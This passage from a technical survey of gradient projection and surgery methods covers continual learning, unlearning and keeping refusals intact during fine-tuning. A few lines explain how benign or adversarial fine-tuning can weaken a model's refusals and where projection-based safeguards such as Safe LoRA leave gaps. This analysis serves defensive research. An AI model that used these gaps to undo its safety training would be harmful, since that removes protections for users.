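Preserving refusals is harder. *SafeGrad*, by Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), applies the same rule with a gradient computed from safety examples. The cosine between that gradient and the gradient from the user's data (their inner product divided by the product of their lengths) was −0.16 when the data was entirely harmful and 0.02 when it was entirely benign. Benign data therefore creates hardly any conflict to remove, yet Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on benign data can weaken refusals. Projecting at every step would not help much either, because gradients with a cosine of 0.02 are already almost orthogonal. The damage must come from something the safety gradient does not capture, such as prompts outside the safety examples or effects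 that build up over many steps.

### PCGrad and the treatment of two equal objectives

GEM protects old tasks from a new one. PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", treats all objectives alike. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, designed it for networks that learn several tasks at once. When the gradients of tasks i and j have a negative inner product, PCGrad replaces gᵢ with

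gᵢ − (⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

It does the same to gⱼ, using the original gᵢ, and adds the results. For gᵢ = (3, 4) and gⱼ = (−1, 0), the altered gradients are (0, 4) and (−0.64, 0.48), which sum to (−0.64, 4.48).

*CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) again treats the two gradients unequally. It trains language-model agents by combining reinforcement learning with imitation of a better-informed teacher. It leaves the protected gradient unchanged, projects only the other one, and adds the two. The table applies each rule to the same pair of gradients and gives the first-order change in each loss per unit of learning rate.

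| Rule | Combined gradient | New loss | Protected loss | Relative weight on the protected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New gradient alone | (3, 4) | −25 | +3 | 0 |
| Plain sum | (2, 4) | −22 | +2 | 1 |
| A-GEM | (0, 4) | −16 | 0 | 3 |
| PCGrad | (−0.64, 4.48) | −16 | −0.64 | 3.57 |
| CORD | (−1, 4) | −13 | −1 | 4 |

CORD also has a variant that projects at every step, which slows progress on both objectives when they agree. If the protected gradient is (1, 0) instead, the ordinary version gives (4, 4), which lowers the new loss at a rate of 28 and the protected loss at a rate of 4. The variant gives (1, 4), which lowers them at rates of 19 and 1.

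PCGrad lowers both losses to first order, but by very unequal amounts. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), a paper on networks that solve physics equations, shows that the ratio of the two decreases depends on the square of the ratio of the gradients' lengths. In the table, the new gradient is five times as long as the protected one, so the new loss falls 25 times as fast. Scaling the projected gradients to equal length before adding them would reduce the ratio of the decreases from 25 to five.

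Yu and colleagues do not claim that conflict is harmful in itself. The plain sum of the gradients gives the steepest descent for the total loss. In the table, the total falls at a rate of 20 under the plain sum and 16.64 under PCGrad. Any advantage for PCGrad on the total must therefore come from second-order effects. Yu and colleagues prove that one PCGrad step reaches a lower total than one ordinary step if the conflict is strong enough given the difference in gradient size, the curvature is high, and the learning rate is large enough. Under these conditions, an ordinary step helps the dominant task less and harms the other task more than a first-order estimate implies.

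Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough learning rate, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed and it stalls. For example, PCGrad projects gradients of (3, 0) and (−1, 0) to zero, although their sum is (2, 0) and ordinary gradient descent would still move. Yu and colleagues consider this stall unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy.

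With three or more objectives, removing one conflict can bring back another. Suppose PCGrad has projected the gradient (3, 4) against (−1, 0) to get (0, 4), and a third objective has the gradient (1, −1). Projecting (0, 4) against this third gradient gives (2, 2), which conflicts with (−1, 0) again. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) predicts that such leftover conflicts become more frequent as the number of tasks grows. PCGrad goes through the other tasks in random order, and its results depend on that order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) takes this dependence as a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

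GEM avoids this problem by handling all its conditions together. In the same example it returns (0, 0), because no part of the new gradient is compatible with both of the others. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) proves that, with smooth losses and a suitable step size, joint projection of this kind leads to a Pareto stationary point, where no small step lowers every loss at once. The proof does not determine which trade-off between the losses training will reach.

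These results describe the gradient before the optimiser processes it. *CORD* points out that AdamW, a variant of Adam, can still change the gradient's direction. *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models* (2026) questions the all-or-nothing choice and removes a variable fraction of the conflicting component. This fraction tended to be higher in the layers that process each word separately than in the attention layers, which combine information across words.

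### The objection from weighted sums

As the last column of the table shows, each of these rules produces a weighted sum of the two gradients. A-GEM's result is what training with a weight of 3 on the protected loss would produce. The only difference is that surgery chooses a new weight at each step. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) proves this in general for PCGrad, which multiplies each task's loss by a changing factor that is partly random when there are more than two tasks. This raises the question of whether changing the weight at each step has any benefit over a good fixed weight.

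Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad and several other multi-task methods with a plain sum of losses on three image benchmarks and on simulated robot control. No method consistently beat the plain sum once it had the usual protections against overfitting and unstable training. PCGrad was also much slower, taking about 35 times as long on a benchmark with 40 tasks. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the multi-task methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which other techniques can do with less computation. They do not rule out settings in which the plain sum would do worse.

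In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) varied the fixed weight. They trained models to translate English into two languages, with French making up 10% to 90% of the examples, and plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other. PCGrad and its rivals matched the results on the curve produced by fixed weights or did worse. In most runs, the weights implied by these methods barely changed, so the methods were in effect using fixed weights. In theory, no algorithm can beat a well-chosen weighted sum trained to convergence when the losses are convex.

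Xin and colleagues also explain how earlier studies could have found gains. Changing which three learning rates they tried shifted the best result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore appear better only because its competitor had a poorly chosen learning rate, even if the study repeats every run with several seeds.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyses linear networks with fewer hidden units than tasks. It shows that some of the best trade-offs between tasks in these networks do not minimise any weighted sum of the task losses, so no fixed weights can find them. If the network is wide enough to fit every task, any positive weights lead to the joint optimum.

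Newer experiments have not settled the matter. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura et al., 2025) compared PCGrad with the best of 20 fixed weightings of the task losses on three vision benchmarks, and the fixed weighting did better on all three. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, it did 1.4% better on average than separate networks for each task, while PCGrad did 10.1% worse. Searching for the best weighting took roughly 8 to 12 times as long as one PCGrad run. *AutoScale* also proposes a method that shortens this time by choosing the weights during a single run, with results close to those of the full search.

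*CORD* gives the most direct evidence for gradient surgery. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, adding it to three existing training recipes raised success rates by 1.5, 3.9 and 15.9 percentage points. On WebShop, a simulated shop, it helped two of the recipes by almost 4 points each and made no real difference to the third. But these comparisons keep each recipe's existing weight and use one training run per setting, so they do not show that surgery beats a weighted sum with a better weight.

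The objection applies most directly when all the data is available and a developer can try several weights. In continual learning and safety preservation, the corresponding weighted sum is replay. Surgery methods use the same stored examples, so the fair comparison is with replay at a tuned weight. Surgery may still be useful when there is no time to search for a weight or when the right weight changes during training.

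### Staying inside and staying outside are the same operation

Gradient surgery depends on the sign of the inner product between two gradients, whereas projection onto a subspace involves no such sign, because a subspace that contains a direction also contains its opposite. If P is the orthogonal projector onto a subspace S, then I − P projects onto the orthogonal complement of S, so keeping updates orthogonal to S is the same as keeping them inside that complement.

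Null-space methods keep updates inside a subspace, but that subspace contains every direction the recorded inputs do not use, so these methods treat any direction missing from the record as free to change. Their errors therefore resemble those of other methods that project out protected directions.

The practical difference lies in how a method treats directions about which nothing is known. Suppose that measurements identify some directions as sensitive and others as harmless, and leave the rest unclassified. Call the corresponding subspaces H, K and R, and assume that they are orthogonal and together fill the whole space. Projecting out H leaves the parts of the update in K and R. Projecting onto K leaves only the part in K. The two results differ by

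(I − P_H)Δw − P_KΔw = P_RΔw

which is exactly the unclassified part of the update. With complete lists, R is empty and the choice makes no difference.

When the list of classified directions is incomplete, projecting out sensitive directions and projecting onto harmless ones give different updates. Suppose the new gradient is (3, 4, 12), where the first direction is known to be sensitive, the second is known to be harmless, and the third is unclassified. Projecting out the first direction gives (0, 4, 12), which lowers the new loss at a rate of 160. Projecting onto the second gives (0, 4, 0), which lowers it at a rate of 16.

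If the third direction is harmless, projecting onto the second direction gives up 90% of the safe progress with no gain in safety. If the third direction is sensitive, and the full protected gradient is (−1, 0, −1), projecting out only the first direction raises the protected loss at a rate of 12, while projecting onto the second leaves it unchanged. Omitting a direction therefore reduces safety when the method projects out sensitive directions, and reduces learning when it projects onto trusted ones.

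Mistaking a harmless direction for a sensitive one only slows learning, but mistaking a sensitive direction for a harmless one allows damaging updates. Projecting onto a trusted subspace is therefore the more cautious choice only if its list of harmless directions is reliable. It is hard to show that a direction is harmless because this requires testing everything worth protecting, whereas a single example can show that a direction is sensitive.

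Safe LoRA uses the alignment displacement as its trusted direction. Safety training moved the weights in this direction, so moving them further the same way may well be safe. But an update equal to minus the displacement would return the model to its base version and undo the safety training, and the projection would leave that update unchanged because it lies in the same subspace.

### What each choice costs in learning

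For a single protected loss and a very short step, the only sensitive direction is the gradient of that loss, so in theory projecting it out seems to restrict the update very little. The number of sensitive directions grows because a protected behaviour covers many prompts, each with its own gradient, and because longer steps introduce second-order effects.

Projecting onto a small subspace slows learning from the first step. First-order progress shrinks to the share of the gradient's squared length that survives projection. In the earlier example of 200 directions among a million weights, that share averaged 0.02% for a random update. Matching the original progress would take a learning rate 5,000 times as high, and the weight change would be about 70 times as long as without projection. All of that movement would be within the 200 trusted directions, but tests of those directions with short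 movements may not predict the effect of such a long one. The method is practical only if the trusted subspace is large or the new task happens to depend on those directions.

A simple calculation shows when opening an unclassified direction is worth the risk. Suppose the new loss has a constant slope u along it, while the protected loss has no slope at the start but a curvature of λ. After T steps the weights have moved a distance of Tηu. The new loss has fallen by Tηu², and the protected loss has risen by ½λ(Tηu)². The ratio of harm to gain is

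½λTη

With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, the harm is 5% of the gain after 100 steps and equals the gain after 2,000. Allowing updates along the same unclassified direction can therefore be worthwhile in a short fine-tuning run but not in a long one.

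## Continual learning experiments

In continual learning, researchers have mostly tested projection on small image classifiers that learn between five and twenty tasks in sequence. They usually report the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of the sequence and backward transfer, which is the average change in a task's accuracy between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence. Negative backward transfer means forgetting. Both measures are needed because a network can avoid forgetting by learning nothing after its first task.

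### The first test of orthogonal gradient descent

Farajtabar and colleagues used permuted MNIST, the shuffled-digit problem described earlier. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units for five passes over each task's data. They kept 200 output gradients per task and compared the method with A-GEM and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the fifth task.

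| Method | First task | Fifth task | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 60.6 | 92.4 | 79.6 |
| EWC | 64.5 | 93.0 | 80.6 |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 79.5 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| A-GEM | 85.5 | 93.9 | 89.4 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 93.2 | 88.4 | 91.1 |

Orthogonal gradient descent closed more than half of the gap between plain and joint training on the first task. It also learned the fifth task as well as plain training did, so five tasks were too few for the projection to hinder learning. A-GEM retained more accuracy on the first task, but unlike orthogonal gradient descent, it stores raw examples. Orthogonal gradient descent retained more than A-GEM on two other digit problems. With rotated digits, final first-task accuracy was 75.6% for orthogonal gradient descent and 72.6% for A-GEM. When each task was to tell two digits apart, the figures were 98.6% and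 92.9%.

These results used a learning rate of 0.001. Larger rates weaken the method, and it sometimes did worse than A-GEM at those rates. Every method compared did badly when the tasks were very different, for example when the digits were rotated by more than 90 degrees.

### What strict projection costs

Saha and colleagues found that Gradient Projection Memory did much better than orthogonal gradient descent on a longer sequence of ten permuted-digit tasks. Its average accuracy after the last task was 93.9%, compared with 82.6% for orthogonal gradient descent and 96.7% for joint training. Forgetting was 3 percentage points, compared with 14 for orthogonal gradient descent.

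The next experiments used photographs. Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes of small pictures into ten tasks, and split miniImageNet divides 100 classes into twenty. Forgetting was zero to two decimal places on both. Average accuracy was 72.5% on split CIFAR-100 and 60.4% on split miniImageNet, compared with 79.6% and 69.5% for joint training. Since the network forgot almost nothing, it must have learned the tasks less well in the first place. Projection may have limited its learning, but joint training may also have scored higher because it lets the data of one task improve the features used for another.

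A later method gives a more direct estimate of the cost. Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, start from the observation that old inputs use some of the stored directions much more than others. Strict projection blocks them all equally. Their method removes only a fraction λᵢ of the gradient's component along stored direction i. For the first task,

λᵢ = (α + 1)σᵢ / (ασᵢ + σ₁)

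where σᵢ is the singular value of that direction, σ₁ is the largest singular value, and α is a setting. The strongest direction has λ = 1 and stays blocked. With α = 10, a direction with a tenth of the largest singular value has λ = 0.55, so 45% of the component survives. A very large α brings back strict projection.

This raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 76.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 60.4% to 62.8% on miniImageNet, closing about half of the gap to joint training on CIFAR-100 and a quarter on miniImageNet. Accuracy immediately after training on each task was about 5 and 4 points higher, respectively, than under strict projection, with subsequent forgetting of about 1 and 1.5 points. On these benchmarks, strict projection therefore lowered accuracy on new tasks by several points to prevent a much smaller loss on old ones.

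Scaling also delays the point at which a network has no room left to learn new tasks, but it does not remove the limit. The fractions blocked along a direction add up over successive tasks, and the direction is fully blocked when they reach 1. Saha and Roy found that after twenty tasks, 37% of the stored directions in the last layer before the classifier were fully blocked in one network, and 18% in another. Their reinforcement learning test also suggests that scaling leaves more room for later tasks. An agent learned six Atari games in sequence and collected 12% more reward with scaled projection than with strict projection, which did particularly badly on the fifth game.

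In the Atari test, Saha and Roy also found that passing projected gradients into Adam brought back catastrophic forgetting, as expected from the theory. They projected Adam's output instead, as Adam-NSCL does.

Other methods relax the restriction selectively. Trust Region Gradient Projection (TRGP) selects the old tasks most related to the new one and learns to rescale the old weights along those tasks' directions. *CODE-CL* (2024) uses conceptors, which are matrices that act as soft projectors. They weaken each direction by an amount that depends on how strongly the old inputs used it. CODE-CL also learns new combinations of the directions that old and new tasks share. The paper reports higher accuracy than earlier methods with minimal forgetting, and better transfer to new tasks whose features overlap with those of old tasks.

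### Training along small singular directions

In February 2026, Pham and colleagues published NESS, described earlier, which builds the restriction into the weights. It permits the directions with the smallest singular values. They also reran the older methods with five random seeds each, so their comparison is more useful. The third benchmark, 5-Datasets, treats five unrelated image collections as five tasks. Each cell gives average accuracy in per cent, with backward transfer in percentage points in brackets. The NESS figures are for the version with ordinary momentum.

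| Method | CIFAR-100 | 5-Datasets | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Projection Memory | 71.6 (−0.3) | 90.6 (−1.2) | 63.6 (−1.4) |
| Scaled projection | 76.0 (−1.2) | 90.5 (−1.8) | 64.5 (−0.5) |
| TRGP | 75.2 (+0.1) | 92.8 (−0.1) | 62.7 (−1.2) |
| NESS | 72.5 (0.0) | 90.2 (−0.6) | 63.7 (+0.4) |

NESS imposes much the same restriction as strict projection, so its accuracy is close to Gradient Projection Memory's. It forgets less, but on CIFAR-100 it is 3.5 points less accurate than scaled projection. Unlike Gradient Projection Memory, which needs only the directions it has stored, NESS needs a pass through the inputs of earlier tasks to find the permitted directions. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in many applications.

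The gain from scaling held up on CIFAR-100, where it was 4.4 points. On 5-Datasets, scaling produced no gain and slightly more forgetting. On miniImageNet, the gain was under a point, while results for both methods varied by more than 2 points between seeds.

Overlap between tasks plausibly explains the difference. The CIFAR-100 tasks are all made up of similar photographs, so the inputs of a new task lie largely in directions that old tasks already use. Strict projection then removes much of the gradient, including useful parts, and scaling restores some of these. The collections in 5-Datasets have less in common, so a new task benefits less from the old directions. Hess and colleagues also list substantial overlap between input spaces as a condition under which orthogonal projection works poorly or fails. TRGP did gain 2 points on 5-Datasets, but it stores separate scaling weights for every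 task, which add parameters to the network.

None of the methods noticeably improved performance on old tasks. The largest positive value in the table, 0.4 points for NESS on miniImageNet, is smaller than its standard deviation of 0.6. This is expected, because leaving the old outputs unchanged also prevents them from improving.

In these reruns, a method that adds data augmentation and a search for flat minima, where the loss changes little as the weights move, had the best result on miniImageNet, 68.6%. Without the augmentation, it reached 67.7%. On that benchmark, how the network trained within the permitted directions mattered more than the choice among these projection rules.

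### Stale gradients and the wrong kind of orthogonality

Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati (2025) provide some evidence in *ONG* of how much outdated gradients harm orthogonal gradient descent (OGD). They trained a small network on 15 permuted-digit tasks with ordinary OGD and with a variant called OGD+. After each task, OGD+ recomputes the output gradients of some stored old examples at the current weights and adds the new gradients to the protected set. Final accuracy on the first task was 38.9% with ordinary OGD and 74.7% with OGD+. On 15 rotated-digit tasks, the corresponding figures were 41.8% and 69.7%.

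Part of the improvement may come from protecting more directions, because OGD+ adds the new gradients without deleting the old ones. But ordinary OGD lost accuracy mostly on the oldest tasks, whose gradients were the most out of date, and the two methods had almost the same accuracy on the last few tasks. OGD+ also has to store old examples, which OGD was meant to avoid.

Yadav and colleagues' August 2025 paper is mainly about a failed attempt to combine projection with the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to a movement in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse lengthens steps in directions that hardly affect the predictions and shortens the others. They applied this to both the new and the stored gradients, then projected as usual. Average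 accuracy on the permuted digits fell from 82.7% to 32.5%. Accuracy on the last task rose from 93.4% to 96.4%, but accuracy on the first was only 5.4%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

They attribute this to a tension between the two geometries. The tension arises because their updates are orthogonal to the rescaled output gradients, not to the output gradients themselves. Suppose the output gradient is (1, 1) and the inverse Fisher matrix multiplies the second entry by 0.1, so the stored direction is (1, 0.1). The update (0.1, −1) is orthogonal to the stored direction, but its inner product with the true gradient is −0.9, so the old output changes considerably. Projecting the rescaled update against the original output gradients would have avoided this particular error, though the result might no longer be a descent direction for the new loss.

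### Projecting only some updates

Storing and comparing thousands of gradients takes a lot of memory and computation. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, try to reduce both by treating each layer's update in one of three ways. The method finds the largest cosine similarity between the new gradient and a random sample of stored ones. If the similarity is high, the method applies the update unchanged. If it is intermediate, the method projects the update, and if it is low, the method discards it.

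On split MNIST, selective projection cut memory use from 1,442 to 154 megabytes. The effect on accuracy was mixed. With five permuted-digit tasks, its average accuracy was between 76.1% and 78.9%, depending on the threshold, compared with 79.3% for orthogonal gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, it was 2.8 points behind at its best threshold. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, selective projection averaged 26.3% and orthogonal gradient descent averaged 20.9%.

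The first of the three rules can accept an update that conflicts with a stored gradient. Its score is the largest sampled cosine, so a new gradient that aligns closely with one stored gradient scores high even if it conflicts with another. Singh and colleagues argue that a high score makes an update safe because even the worst sampled cosine is then non-negative, but a high maximum doesn't guarantee this.

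On split MNIST, the orthogonal gradient descent baseline kept accuracy on the first task at 99.9% but reached only 42.7% on the fifth. Its average over the five tasks was 68.0%, lower than the 75.7% from plain training, while Synaptic Intelligence, which penalises changes to important weights, averaged 97.0%. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, accuracy ended at around 10% on the first task, which is chance level for ten classes, and at 66% or more on the last.

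In the split MNIST experiment, the memory figure implies about 600 stored gradients in a network with more than 600,000 weights. Over 99.9% of the directions in weight space therefore remained free, so a shortage of free directions cannot explain the result. The new gradients may have fallen largely within the few blocked directions, or training may have been too short. Farajtabar and colleagues had obtained at least 98% on all five tasks of the same benchmark, but they made five passes over the data instead of two and used a separate output layer for each task. Scores for orthogonal gradient descent evidently depend heavily on such choices.

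### Does projection add anything to replay?

Hess and colleagues report that replay consistently achieves higher final accuracy than A-GEM and GEM. They suspected that the two methods were wrong to optimise only the loss on the new task, and that applying projection to the joint loss from replay might help.

When training on a new task begins, accuracy on old tasks often drops sharply and then recovers. Hess and colleagues found this "stability gap" even when the network could train on all the old data. Choosing better examples therefore cannot remove the gap, but taking a different path through weight space might.

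The experiments were preregistered and covered four benchmarks. Adding A-GEM's projection to replay made no significant difference to the size of the drop or to final accuracy. In some CIFAR-100 runs, there were no conflicts for it to remove. Adding GEM's projection raised final accuracy on rotated digits from 91.9% to 93.7% but lowered it on the other three benchmarks: from 48.6% to 23.9% on one version of CIFAR-100, from 22.8% to 7.1% on another, and from 16.9% to 4.7% on miniImageNet. The digit result shows that the route can matter, but on this evidence, a developer who can replay old data has little reason to add either projection.

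### Labelled tasks, known data and language models

The accuracy figures depend heavily on whether the network is given the task label at test time. Most of the photograph experiments provide it and give each task its own unrestricted output layer, so the network has to choose among only five or ten classes. Hess and colleagues used one output layer for all tasks, and even replay with every old example reached only 32.2% on split CIFAR-100, less than half the figure for Gradient Projection Memory with task labels. Their network and training schedule also differed, so the labels do not account for the whole gap. But Saha and colleagues found that a replay method beat theirs when the network had to distinguish the classes of all tasks at once, and they expect some replay to be unavoidable in that setting.

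The benchmarks also assume that the method can record each task before it ends. This is seldom possible for a language model's pre-training, since whoever fine-tunes the model rarely has the pre-training data. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) treats the model's general knowledge as an additional first task that needs the same protection as the later ones. It uses the standard projection rule but has to estimate the gradients for that first task. An error in the estimate has the same effect as an incomplete record.

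Other recent work adapts projection to the scale of language models. *Muon-OGD* (2026) combines it with Muon, an optimiser that may train large models more efficiently than AdamW. The paper gives privacy and data governance as reasons to avoid replay at this scale. It also cites TRACE, a benchmark that tests a much wider range of abilities than image classification does, covering specialist subjects, several languages, programming and mathematics.

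*Beyond Retention* (2026) saves computation by storing and projecting gradients only for the two thin LoRA matrices. This loses part of the guarantee that exact null-space projection gives in a linear layer, because the layer's output depends on the product BA. For example, if both matrices are the number 1, the gradient of their product is (1, 1), and the update (t, −t) is orthogonal to it. The update still changes the product to (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t², a drop of 1% when t = 0.1 and 25% when t = 0.5. After projection, the method passes the gradients to a standard optimiser such as AdamW. Saha and Roy's Atari experiments used the same order with Adam, and forgetting returned.

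*Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026) studies agents that learn by revising written descriptions of their skills. Projection doesn't literally apply to these revisions because two revisions of a text have no natural inner product. Even if their numerical representations are orthogonal, the agent's earlier behaviour may still change. The paper therefore keeps the goal of orthogonal gradient descent, which is to preserve earlier behaviour, but doesn't use its gradient projection.

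Finally, these experiments don't include anyone trying to undo the protection. The test images for an old task come from the same source as the recorded ones, so protecting typical inputs is enough for a high score. Someone trying to get around a model's refusals can choose unusual prompts or fine-tune the model on data selected to weaken those refusals. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, and a weakness that affects one prompt in a thousand would barely change the average score on ordinary test examples.

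## Unlearning experiments

In continual learning, harm comes from gradients that point in opposite directions. In unlearning it comes from gradients that agree. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, moves the weights up the slope of the ordinary loss on the forget set. If g_f is the gradient of that loss and g_r is the gradient of the loss on the retain set, one step changes the retained loss by about

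η⟨g_r, g_f⟩

which is positive when the two gradients agree. They often do, because forget and retain examples usually come from the same training set and depend on the same abilities. *UNO* (2025), a paper on generative models, warns that ascent can delete retained knowledge when g_f has a large component along g_r. The usual remedy is to add a retain loss, so that training climbs on the forget set while descending on the retain set. *UNO* gives examples of catastrophic forgetting under ascent alone and under ascent alternating with descent.

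Projection methods remove the part of the forget-set gradient, g_f, that lies in a subspace built from the retain set, then perform gradient ascent along the remainder. To first order, this leaves the loss on the retain set unchanged. How much the model forgets depends on the part of g_f that remains after projection.

Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the usual classification loss has no maximum, so every experiment needs a target accuracy. For deleted examples, the target is usually the accuracy of a model trained without them. For a whole class or a dangerous subject, it is zero or chance accuracy.

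### Projecting out the retained data's main directions

Projected-Gradient Unlearning (Hoang et al., 2023) applies the null-space rule to image classifiers. The abstract describes the avoided directions as unimportant for the retained data, but the algorithm subtracts the directions most important for that data.

When the original training ends, the method stores a decomposition of RRᵀ for each layer, where the columns of R are the layer's inputs. When a deletion request arrives, it runs the forget examples through the network and computes

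R_rR_rᵀ = RRᵀ − R_fR_fᵀ

where the subscripts mark the retained and forgotten inputs. The developer therefore needs only the examples to be deleted. The method finds the leading directions of the result and projects them out of every update. It replaces ascent with a loss that falls as the probability of the true class falls, and it stops early to avoid forgetting too much.

Hoang and colleagues tested their method by making a classifier unlearn 500 aeroplane pictures from its training data, CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Error on the removed pictures rose to 9.9%, compared with 9.3% after retraining from scratch, and error on new pictures was almost the same for both. Unlearning took 88 seconds, while retraining took 1,021. An attacker trying to tell whether the model had seen the removed pictures did only slightly better than chance.

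About 4,500 other aeroplane pictures stayed in the retain set, so the retain and forget sets must have shared most of their strong directions. The method probably succeeded because the target was modest. To raise the error from almost nothing to 10%, the network only had to lose details specific to the 500 pictures, and those details could lie in weaker directions below the cut-off.

A harder test used mislabelled training pictures, such as cats labelled as dogs. The network had to replace the wrong label with the right one, and predicting the right label depends on the same features as the retained data. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that plain projection compromises unlearning here. In the last layer they switched to TRGP, which lets the network rescale its weights along the protected directions. With half the training set mislabelled, accuracy recovered from 45.4% to 83.1%, compared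 with 86.9% for a network trained only on the clean half.

### Few retained examples

OrthoGrad, which Shamsian and colleagues introduced in March 2025, is for developers who have only a small sample of the retained data. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the average gradient g_f on a batch from the forget set.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in a batch from the retain set.
3. Turn the retain gradients into orthogonal directions of length one and project them out of g_f, which leaves g_f⊥.
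4. Update the LoRA weights by η[(1 − α)g_f⊥ − αḡ_r], where ḡ_r is the average retain gradient and α sets the balance between forgetting and retaining.

Shamsian and colleagues tested OrthoGrad by making Whisper-Tiny, a small speech recogniser, unable to transcribe one speaker. The original model got 11.1% of words wrong on other people's speech. This rose to 85.9% after gradient ascent with a retain loss, but only to 14.0% after OrthoGrad. On new recordings of the target speaker, the OrthoGrad model's error was 98.5%.

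Projecting out every retain example's gradient was more reliable than projecting out only the average. It reduced the error on other speech from 29.4% to 26.9%, and the standard deviation across the five target speakers from 14 points to 0.6. The average version also forgot less reliably, with an error of only 64% on new recordings of the target speaker. Restricting the per-example version to LoRA weights reduced its error on other speech to 16.4%, a larger improvement than using separate gradients did. The retain term accounted for the rest of the improvement.

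The table gives the accuracy of image classifiers in per cent. Accuracy on the forget set should fall to the original test accuracy when the model unlearns random examples, and to zero when it unlearns a whole class. In the CIFAR-10 rows, the retain set came from a different image dataset with the same ten classes.

| Task | Original test accuracy | Ascent with retain loss: forget set | Ascent with retain loss: test | OrthoGrad: forget set | OrthoGrad: test |
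|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, random examples | 69.8 | 79.0 | 69.7 | 70.0 | 67.6 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, random examples | 81.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 81.0 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-10, substitute retain set, random examples | 82.0 | 21.4 | 19.9 | 81.0 | 68.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, one class | 69.8 | 28.9 | 67.1 | 0.5 | 67.3 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, one class | 81.1 | 0.1 | 77.2 | 0.1 | 80.7 |
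| CIFAR-10, substitute retain set, one class | 82.0 | 0.8 | 51.2 | 0.5 | 68.9 |

OrthoGrad came close to the forgetting target every time, while gradient ascent with a retain loss caused almost no forgetting in the first row and far too much in the third. With the substitute retain set, OrthoGrad still lowered test accuracy by about 13 points. Fine-tuning on the substitute images without unlearning lowered it by about 14, so incomplete protection may not be the main cause.

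Removing a whole class doesn't seem to require projection. SSD, a method that shrinks the weights most tied to the forget set, removed the class completely from both ImageNet networks and kept slightly higher test accuracy than OrthoGrad. SSD barely worked on random examples, where OrthoGrad did best. Computing separate gradients also makes OrthoGrad slower. On the vision transformer, it took about twice as long to remove a class as gradient ascent with a retain loss.

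### Generated stand-ins for missing data

*Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the developer has no retained data. Its method, ZS-PAG, alters each forget picture slightly until the model assigns it to the class the model had ranked second. About 100 altered pictures per class stand in for the retained data. ZS-PAG builds a subspace from the layer inputs these altered pictures produce, and projects it out while training the network on new labels for the forget pictures. It chooses the labels that it estimates would most help the remaining classes.

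Chen and colleagues made a model forget one digit from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Accuracy on the other digits was 95.6%, about the same as before, and accuracy on the forgotten digit was 0.2%. Gradient ascent with real retained data did slightly better, at 96.2% and 0.0%. Without that data, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the other digits to 57.0%.

Further tests separated the effect of the projection from that of the labels. With random labels, accuracy on the other digits was 80.4% without projection, 95.0% with a subspace computed from the altered pictures, and 59.1% with a random subspace. Whether projection helped therefore depended on the choice of subspace.

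The altered pictures work surprisingly well. At the first layer they are almost identical to the pictures the network is supposed to forget, so projecting out their directions there should block much of the forgetting. The classes separate in later layers, where most of the useful change probably takes place.

Removal was less complete when measured by an attack that guesses whether an example was in the training set. After three digits were removed, the attack succeeded 47.8% of the time, compared with 39.4% for a retrained network and 67.6% for the original.

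### Language models

*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), adds a projection step to several existing unlearning methods for language models. It removes the part of the forgetting update that lies in the span of gradients from a small retain batch, then adds the full retain update. Because Adam rescales gradients, the method defines orthogonality in coordinates rescaled the same way.

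The retain gradients come from a loss that measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of a frozen copy. These gradients are zero at the first step, so, as with A-GEM, the protection begins only after the model has started to drift.

The table shows results on two benchmarks. TOFU contains questions about invented authors, and its scores, from 0 to 1, measure how easily a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reproduces the answers. The model had to forget 5% of the authors. WMDP-cyber contains multiple-choice questions on hazardous computer security, and the retained score is accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. WMDP-cyber and MMLU have four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%. NPO trains the model to assign a lower probability to its old answers than a frozen reference model does, SimNPO omits the reference model, and WGA is a reweighted form of gradient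 ascent.

| Benchmark and base method | Forget score, no projection | Forget score, projection | Retained score, no projection | Retained score, projection |
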